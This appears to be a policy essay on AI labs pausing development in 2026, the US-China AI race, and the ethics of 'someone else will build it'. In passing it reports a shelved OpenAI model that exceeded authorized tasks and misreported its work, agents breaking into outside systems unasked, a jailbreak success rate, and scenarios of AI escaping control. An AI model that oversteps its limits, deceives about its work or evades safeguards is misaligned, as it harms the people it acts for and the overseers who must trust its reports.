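OpenAI halted work on its most capable models again on September 20, according to *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), SnipVote's AI-written digest of a report in The Verge. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said pausing training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position. Companies have an interest in describing restraint as harmful to them, so the claim means little without a figure.

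Then, at the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within the tasks people had authorized, and the other measured how it reported what it had done.

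Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice, because people expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but it was easier than it looks. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a customer who gave it access to a company's software might not come back. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra and two companion models, Sol and Luna, in the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation delayed one upgrade by a month or two.

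Safety may not have been the only motive for these pauses. Siegler lists explanations a cynic would give, such as running out of computing power and trying to control costs before a share offering. The frozen subscriptions show that computing power was in fact short in September. A company short of chips has a reason to train less even if it isn't worried about safety.

Altman also delayed OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu quotes him. He evidently expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. The private investors he was courting might press him too, but he can choose whom to approach, and they can't sell their shares the morning after he announces a delay. OpenAI was still developing products, and on September 29 it presented a long list of new ones designed to work more independently.

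### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

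Investors took the news calmly. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public that autumn at $83 each, and the price had dipped below that the week before the announcement. It rose about 8 percent to $98.85 that morning, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

One morning's price is weak evidence. Amodei had also proposed legislation in the same essay, and investors may have liked the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Still, they didn't punish the company for waiting.

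Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the pause may do little to slow the technology itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

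The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can refine existing models, test ideas on smaller ones and start the big run in January with better methods than they had in November. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks refining its latest models anyway. Outsiders have no better check than the one another reader suggested in reply, that somebody inside the company would probably speak up if the pause were a sham.

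Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company that releases a product six weeks late may lose six weeks of sales while giving the public very little extra time before AI becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's other step requires less sacrifice and may do more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Because each model helps build the next, the wait slows the cycle in every generation. Lifland estimated the effect of continuing the wait throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) made a similar estimate for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

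| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
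| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so one doesn't confirm the other. Gould and Bostock explain that even the longer wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If Anthropic waits alone, a company that did not wait may reach these points first.

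The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In an earlier essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

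### The race to the top

Amodei has another reason for staying near the front. He thinks a successful and careful company can start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety as well as capability. He means that Anthropic's example, and the rewards it earns, will lead other companies to behave better, not that Anthropic must build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

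Hiring is the main mechanism Amodei describes for influencing other AI companies. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

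This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and companies badly want them. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he doesn't say what X was or which company changed. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the signal is sometimes false, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He still thinks the effects are usually good.

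The history of safety policies gives the idea some support. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the others. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their policies. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it gave any rival that wanted to do the same a respectable precedent.

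Mowshowitz's main objection is that by pushing toward superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes part of the point. He writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can still set an example from behind, though with less influence.

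The disagreement is therefore about how much more influence Anthropic would have in first place than in second, and how much its leading would speed up AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe before counting the effect on speed is 17 percent if Anthropic sets its example from second place and 15 percent if it does so from first. If the extra speed from its leading adds 3 percentage points, the total is 18 percent and Anthropic should settle for second. If it adds only 1 point, the total is 16 percent and Anthropic should lead. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic is a poor judge of its own case because it also profits from leading.

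### How long can a leader wait?

A leading company can evidently wait for weeks without losing its position. Anthropic lost twenty days in June and OpenAI gave up an upgrade in the autumn, yet both stayed near the front. A delay of several months is riskier. If a leader stopped improving its public models while others continued, open-weight models would match it in about three months at their recent pace, and its American competitors would probably pass it sooner.

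Slowing down uses up a lead more slowly than stopping does. A company that develops at four-fifths of its rivals' speed loses about six days of its lead each month, so a 93-day lead over open-weight models would last about 15 months. It might last longer, because some open-weight developers train on the answers of leading models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. The lead over another frontier developer may be only a few weeks, which the same policy would use up in a few months.

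A company can lose first place without failing. Google has fallen behind twice and Amazon chose to follow, but both have other businesses. The best precedent for a company whose only business is its models is Anthropic, which waited most of a year in 2022, when it had few customers to lose. P3 is therefore doubtful for any leading company if the delay is a matter of weeks. It may well be true of a year's delay if the company's customers and investors expect the best model, and it would be more clearly true if recursive self-improvement let a rival build a lead that nobody could close.

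It is hard to measure what a company loses by holding back because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not. Anthropic might have sold far more in 2027 if it had begun training in November, or a thief might have stolen its weights. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, but no outsider can know what it would have sold otherwise. The companies that hold back are also the ones that can afford to, so their survival is weak evidence that a start-up with nine months of cash could do the same.

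Neither company really held back alone. OpenAI had already paused when Anthropic put off its training run, which made it easier for Anthropic to wait. If OpenAI had been training at full speed all autumn, a six-week delay might have hurt Anthropic much more, or its managers might never have agreed to it.

Even the longest of these delays is short compared with what some critics want. Lifland argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development. No company has a lead that long, and he thinks the United States doesn't have one over China either.

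## Do the United States and China have to race?

AI companies that say they can't slow down for long usually give China as the reason. No US law can bind Chinese developers, and losing to a hostile state sounds much worse than losing customers. P2 then becomes the claim that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and P3 the claim that coming second would be worse than the danger of hurrying.

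### The case for racing

The US government has adopted the competitive reading as policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", says that the country is racing for global dominance in AI and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain broad economic and military benefits. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect similar statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, though they reject the idea of a race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed P3 when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

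The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a fuller argument in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian governments could use to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. He thought China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously, especially while American laboratories were so poorly protected against theft. He also argued that a lead would help with safety, because both sides would abandon caution in a tight race, whereas a country well ahead could use some of its lead to make AI safe.

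Amodei's position in September 2026 was similar, but he would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He expects those projects to take risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His co-founder Jack Clark had told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would be imbued with authoritarianism, whatever its builders wanted. Clark (2025) also called winning necessary but not sufficient.

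Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains why the company worries about the Chinese Communist Party in particular. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work for them. The party already uses facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control the population of Xinjiang. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so they have time to set the rules for AI.

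*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a government's cruelty at home doesn't show that it threatens other countries. This is a fair objection to assuming that China plans to conquer other countries. But a government with overwhelming power might later use it in ways it doesn't intend now, which is a reason to fear any government in that position, including the American one.

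The reasons for the United States to keep a lead in AI also don't by themselves show that it should develop AI faster. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chip exports, action against Chinese companies that copy American models, and more exports of American AI. None of these measures requires an American company to train a model sooner or test it less. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If that is right, the United States can stay ahead largely by slowing China's progress.

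### From a lead to domination

The best AI models are only a few months ahead of their Chinese rivals. Several things would have to happen for such a lead to become a decisive strategic advantage:

- AI would have to speed up research so much that the gap in capability grew.
- The leader would have to turn better models into weapons, cyberattacks or military plans on a large scale.
- These would have to defeat the rival's nuclear forces, since a country that can still retaliate can still deter.
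- The leader would have to finish before the rival copied, stole or destroyed what it was building.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the leap in military power would have to be extremely fast, because if progress were gradual, other countries would see the danger coming and either keep up or interfere.

Recursive self-improvement is the most likely cause of such a leap. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson accepted that it could produce a durable lead, but only if growth were exponential, and they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The best Chinese open-weight model was still only about three months behind in December. But when progress speeds up, models improve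 more in three months, so a lead in capability can grow even if the lag stays at three months.

No one knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level, being one level ahead would give a country power over everyone behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to reach level 30 while its rival was still at level 15.

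Turning better models into military power may be slow. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe studied electricity and other technologies with many uses, and concluded that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Ding's newsletter later accused Anthropic of treating its views on China as dogma (ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*). Bauschard points out that somebody still has to mine the minerals for a drone, build it and move it to the battlefield.

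Anthropic replies that a government could start using a new ability, such as finding flaws in software, within weeks. This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for drones, because software needs no factory. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its model Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, its government could have exploited the flaws before anyone fixed them. A lead of a few months is worth having in this field, though the advantage shrinks as defenders get similar tools.

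Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to either country using AI to dominate the other. Some analysts fear that AI could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defense reliable. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence, and Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an attacker could enter. Nobody can be sure, and Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about what superintelligence could do are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

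Theft could also end a lead. Security specialists use a five-level scale, and a company at the top level can withstand the best-equipped states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally at level two or three and that reaching level four or five would probably take more than a few months.

### What is China trying to do?

There is good evidence that Chinese companies want to build AGI and that the Chinese government wants AI throughout the economy and the army. There is much less evidence that the government is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world, though the three claims often get mixed together.

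China's published plans are mostly about using AI. A 2017 plan set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which doesn't require China to have the world's best model.

China's military aims are similar. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, writes that for China, winning the AI race means deploying AI in its armed forces most effectively. Under a policy called civil-military fusion, the government expects private companies to help. According to Anthropic, Chinese strategists hope AI will let their forces catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it, and the army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is a serious military program, but it doesn't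 depend on reaching superintelligence first.

Some company leaders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final aim. P2 doesn't require a government plan, because a Chinese company could build the technology for commercial reasons and the state could then take it over.

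The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American-linked actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were in such a race, at least in public. Writing in 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that many leading models have open weights. The evidence has since become less clear. Anthropic says that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves, although Kimi K3.1 Pro is an exception.

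The United States hasn't behaved consistently either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a Chinese lead would threaten American survival.

China's intentions are hard to read mainly because it is short of chips. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say that scarce computing power is one of their chief constraints. A government with little interest in superintelligence would encourage companies to make good use of existing models, but so would a government that wanted superintelligence and lacked the computing power to build it. Chinese behavior so far fits both explanations. If Beijing gathered most of the country's advanced chips into one secret project, that would be much better evidence of a race than its enthusiasm for robots and AI agents.

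The words "whatever we do" in P2 are also doubtful. Chinese companies have trained models on answers from American models, a method called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese companies used for distillation. Rivals also learn from seeing what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It revealed little about the method, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

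Anthropic cites this copying as a reason for stronger defenses. The copying also suggests that China would advance more slowly if the United States did. China's progress wouldn't stop, because its excellent researchers would carry on without American models to learn from. But a US government that treats China's speed as fixed will overestimate how much it loses by slowing down.

### How much time does the United States have?

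Under Amodei's rule, a lead of three months allows a slowdown that delays development by three months. But the United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the lead in computing power at about nine to one and argues that this lead will matter more as AI takes over research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

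Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety rules would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. A country that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's could still train one about 9.8 times as large. This is a strong reply to politicians who oppose such rules because of competition with China, but it doesn't settle whether the United States could pause for several years without falling behind.

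Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If the largest American company owns three of the nine, it has only three times as much as a single Chinese national project. If smuggling doubles China's supply, the ratio falls to 1.5. The American lead in total computing power is therefore reassuring only if export controls work and the government could combine its companies' resources in an emergency. A long pause would also give China time to improve its own chip industry.

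### Could racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else, and governments know this, an American project would threaten China's survival and give China a reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it succeeded.

The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, but that would be very hard because the project would need huge data centers. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but in such a close race the United States would have no time to spare for safety. If China can steal the models, the United States is building them for its rival. Better security against spies could prevent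 that, but it would give China more reason to attack.

Winning the race would bring further dangers. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system could also use it to overpower the American government, which might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

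Katzke and Futerman grant that a government might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building looks safer. Holding back looks better if building also adds more than 10 percentage points of risk from war or a coup. It also looks better to someone who expects China to keep control of its system but thinks human extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese domination.

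In one analysis, the race is an assurance game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability c, restraint is worth 10c and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c), or 1 + c. Restraint is better when c is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even weak inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

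The weakest part of the argument is the table's assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. People who favor racing think being left behind would be intolerable. If it were worth −90 and the other payoffs stayed the same, restraint would be better only when c was above about 92 percent. The United States might then need very good evidence about China before holding back, even though both countries would prefer that neither raced.

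Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that making AI obedient would not make a race safe. Obedient AI could still help a dictator, provoke a preventive war, cause a series of smaller shocks that add up to a collapse, or gradually take over so many decisions that people lose control without noticing. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the situation P2 describes. They answer that no rival is certain to race, so their case depends heavily on the evidence about China.

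In their October 2026 paper with Rendall, they divide the dangers of a race into losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe it was stronger and refuse to back down. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety, because the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then intimidate or disarm China. It would also have to care enough about safety to slow down, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

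The risk of losing is the least persuasive of the three, since a government that fears losing may respond by speeding up. Rendall and colleagues are also less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centers that look harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible trigger.

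The physicist Aguirre (2025) goes furthest in *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that AGI will absorb power instead of granting it, so AI itself would win the race. If he is right, P3 fails because a country would gain nothing by coming first. China couldn't use superintelligence to dominate anyone, since it would lose control too. But the argument requires near certainty that nobody could control such a system, and nobody has built one to find out. If China had even a fair chance of keeping control, there would again be reason to fear Chinese domination.

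Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. Amodei can consistently fear both outcomes, since either is possible, but he needs some reason to think American companies would be safer. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In US government tests with a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are weak evidence of whether a far more capable model would obey its own developer, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

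The critics of racing agree partly because they work together. Dung and Aguirre also contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Together, their arguments imply that a race to superintelligence invites war and disaster if superintelligence would bring decisive power, and offers little to win if it wouldn't. This reasoning leaves out advantages that are large but not decisive. China wouldn't risk nuclear war to stop the United States from gaining somewhat better cyberweapons and a faster-growing economy, but the United States would still want them. Most of what Anthropic says about a lead of 12 to 24 months concerns advantages of this kind.

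### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because competition in AI has no endpoint like the moon landing that ended the space race. A country that gets ahead has to keep working to stay ahead, while its discoveries leak to its rival. The only way to win permanently, they argue, would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission, and officials should say so openly if that is their goal.

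They recognize some exceptions to the rule that knowledge leaks. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in machines for making advanced chips have kept their advantage for decades, because factories and manufacturing skill are much harder to copy than a research paper. This fits Anthropic's view that controls on chips and chipmaking tools can preserve a lead in a way that new training methods can't.

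A country can have a lasting advantage without winning a final victory. Britain never permanently won a naval race, but its navy dominated the oceans for most of the nineteenth century, and other countries had to plan around it. Anthropic agrees that "race" wrongly suggests a final victory, but argues that countries will keep competing for advantage and that the stronger side will shape the rules. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, and disagree with Anthropic mainly about how large and durable it could be.

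The word "race" still matters because it affects which policies look reasonable. If the first country to reach a certain level of AI wins everything, almost no safety measure is worth a day's delay. Otherwise, a government can compare the harm from a month's delay with the benefit, as it does when it decides how long to test a drug. Calling the competition a race may also help create one, as Arbel and Tokson warn, because each country can take the other's investment as proof of hostile plans. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan.

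### Sabotage instead of speed

A country that fears a rival's superintelligence could also try to stop the rival from building it. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warned that officials who saw defeat as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Under their alternative, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), each great power threatens to disable any project that aims at dominance. A country would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

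If the threat worked, P2 would be false, because a country could keep its rival from building superintelligence without building it first. Racing would also be pointless, since a project that got too far ahead would be the first target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat could provide time for safety research and negotiation, but doubt it would work for long. Better training methods and chips would eventually let a country make dangerous progress without the giant data centers that others can find and attack.

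They also point out that good defenses would make the arrangement more dangerous. If companies used AI to repair their software and guard their buildings, cyberattacks and covert sabotage might stop working, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced model there.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading, because MAIM requires a country to attack before the danger arrives, based on guesses about what a rival's computers are doing. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake. MAIM also requires both governments to agree roughly on how much progress is too much. In 2026, American companies were using commercial models to help build better ones, with no obvious point at which ordinary business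 became a bid for dominance.

### Which beliefs make racing rational?

Suppose racing reduces the chance that China builds a decisive AI system first by 30 percentage points, and that China would have an 80 percent chance of controlling such a system. If Chinese domination counts as a loss of 100, racing prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 24. Suppose racing also adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe three times as bad, which adds an expected loss of 0.06 × 300, or 18. With these invented numbers, racing is worthwhile, but a large enough change in any one of the estimates would reverse the result.

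| Belief | Loss that racing prevents | Loss that racing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 24 | 18 |
| China is less committed, so racing cuts its chance by only 10 points | 8 | 18 |
| China has only a 20 percent chance of controlling the system | 6 | 18 |
| A Chinese lead would do half as much harm | 12 | 18 |

Racing is rational for someone who believes that China is determined to compete and close behind, that a lead would bring lasting power, that the winner would probably control its AI, and that hurrying adds little danger. The last belief is hard to reconcile with the second, because the sudden leap in AI that would make a lead decisive would also make hurrying more dangerous. Someone who considers human extinction far worse than any other loss would need even more confidence that the winner would control its AI.

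The evidence up to December 2026 supports a narrower policy. China is a capable competitor with military ambitions, so the United States has good reason to keep a lead in some fields, such as cyber defense. But nobody has shown that China is rushing to build superintelligence, or that a lead of a few months would be decisive, and American developers have trouble controlling the systems they already have. P3 looks false for a delay of weeks or a set of safety rules. It is much harder to judge for a delay of years, especially if China continued development and obtained more chips.

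Even if every belief in favor of racing is true, export controls might secure the same lead with less danger, but they have risks of their own. Beijing called Amodei's proposal to combine a slowdown with tighter controls a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A lead that makes Americans feel safe enough to slow down could also frighten China into acting sooner. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and he cites a 2025 analysis that considered a Chinese move against Taiwan if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI.

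## Is "someone else will build it" a good reason to build?

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing it. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, with the technology belonging to the world. OpenAI launched that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

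Altman's email was private, so he wasn't trying to sway a regulator, though he did hope to interest a very rich man. He used the replaceability argument, which can serve as an excuse or as a justification. As an excuse, it holds that a person does no wrong by taking part in something harmful, because somebody else would have done the same. As a justification, it holds that the person ought to take part, because somebody else would do it worse. Altman needed the justification, because the excuse gives no reason to found a laboratory.

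### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who can't find work. George has poor health and small children, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will go to a man with no scruples, who would push the research along faster.

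The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He begins with a scientist who improves chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would be better off without the program, but says that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will. Glover assumes that the scientist is right about this, so he can't dismiss the argument by denying the facts.

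A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, compares the world in which George takes the job with the world in which the keener chemist does. If the story is accurate and complete, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. But this reasoning doesn't excuse everyone in his position. If George were the more gifted chemist, his joining would speed up the program, and a consequentialist would tell him to stay away.

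The comparison also has to include what George's rival does if George takes the post. He may find work in a different weapons laboratory, and then the world has two weapons chemists instead of one. Consequentialists can count remote effects too, such as the damage to George of working against his convictions, or the example he sets. An unknown chemist's example has little influence, but a company that the whole industry watches may have more effect through its example than through its products.

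Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarizes Williams's two objections to this reasoning. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, holds people responsible for too much, including what others do. It also makes integrity impossible, because people must drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best consequences. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. On the utilitarian view, he has to treat that commitment as one more preference, outweighed because a stranger is keen to work on nerve gas.

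One could reply that the lives of the people the weapons would kill matter more than George's sense of himself. The objection is serious if he could slow the program by taking the job. It is much weaker if he would only do the same work as the other man for the same pay, because then his refusal would not harm the victims.

People in AI have made George's choice. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports his view that the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic can presumably replace him, as Los Alamos could replace Rotblat, but hiring someone else doesn't undo his public explanation for leaving.

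### Taking part in what others do

A third answer concerns complicity. A getaway driver can't defend himself by showing that the gang had a second driver waiting. He is answerable for the robbery because he knowingly joined it, even if it would have gone ahead without him. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed this idea in *Complicity* (2000), using the 1945 bombing of Dresden as an example. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so no single crew made much difference to the destruction. Kutz argued that each airman was still accountable for it because he intentionally played a part in a joint act.

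Glover reached a similar verdict on tiny contributions while still judging acts by their consequences. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No bandit does any villager a noticeable harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a hundredth of a harm counts as a hundredth of a harm, not as nothing. By the same reasoning, an engineer who adds a thousandth to the danger from AI can't treat that contribution as nothing. But this argument applies only to the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter, not to the excuse that someone else would immediately take the engineer's place.

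Complicity is a relevant objection to "someone else will build it," but an incomplete one. Taking part in a joint act is wrong only if the act itself is wrong, as robbery plainly is. Training a frontier model may be wrong if the developers together impose a danger that nobody has accepted, and may be permissible if the danger is small or the public has agreed to it. A person can also join something bad to limit it, like an official who stays in a cruel government to get people out. We tend to judge such people by whether they did get people out, so the judgment again depends on consequences.

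A further problem for designers is that their work outlasts their reasons for doing it. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* considers a weapons designer whose country faces an aggressor. Saving her family and country may be reason enough to do the work, but the design will still exist after the war, when people she can't control may use it to do unjustifiable harm. Similarly, a careful AI developer is responsible for more than its own model, because its rivals learn from its methods and some of them will be less careful.

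### Does a new builder replace anyone?

In George's story there is only one post, so whoever takes it keeps someone else out. AI companies face no such limit. When Altman and Musk started OpenAI, Google didn't close its laboratories. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI. By then, eight years after an email about getting to AI before Google, there were four American frontier developers when there might have been one.

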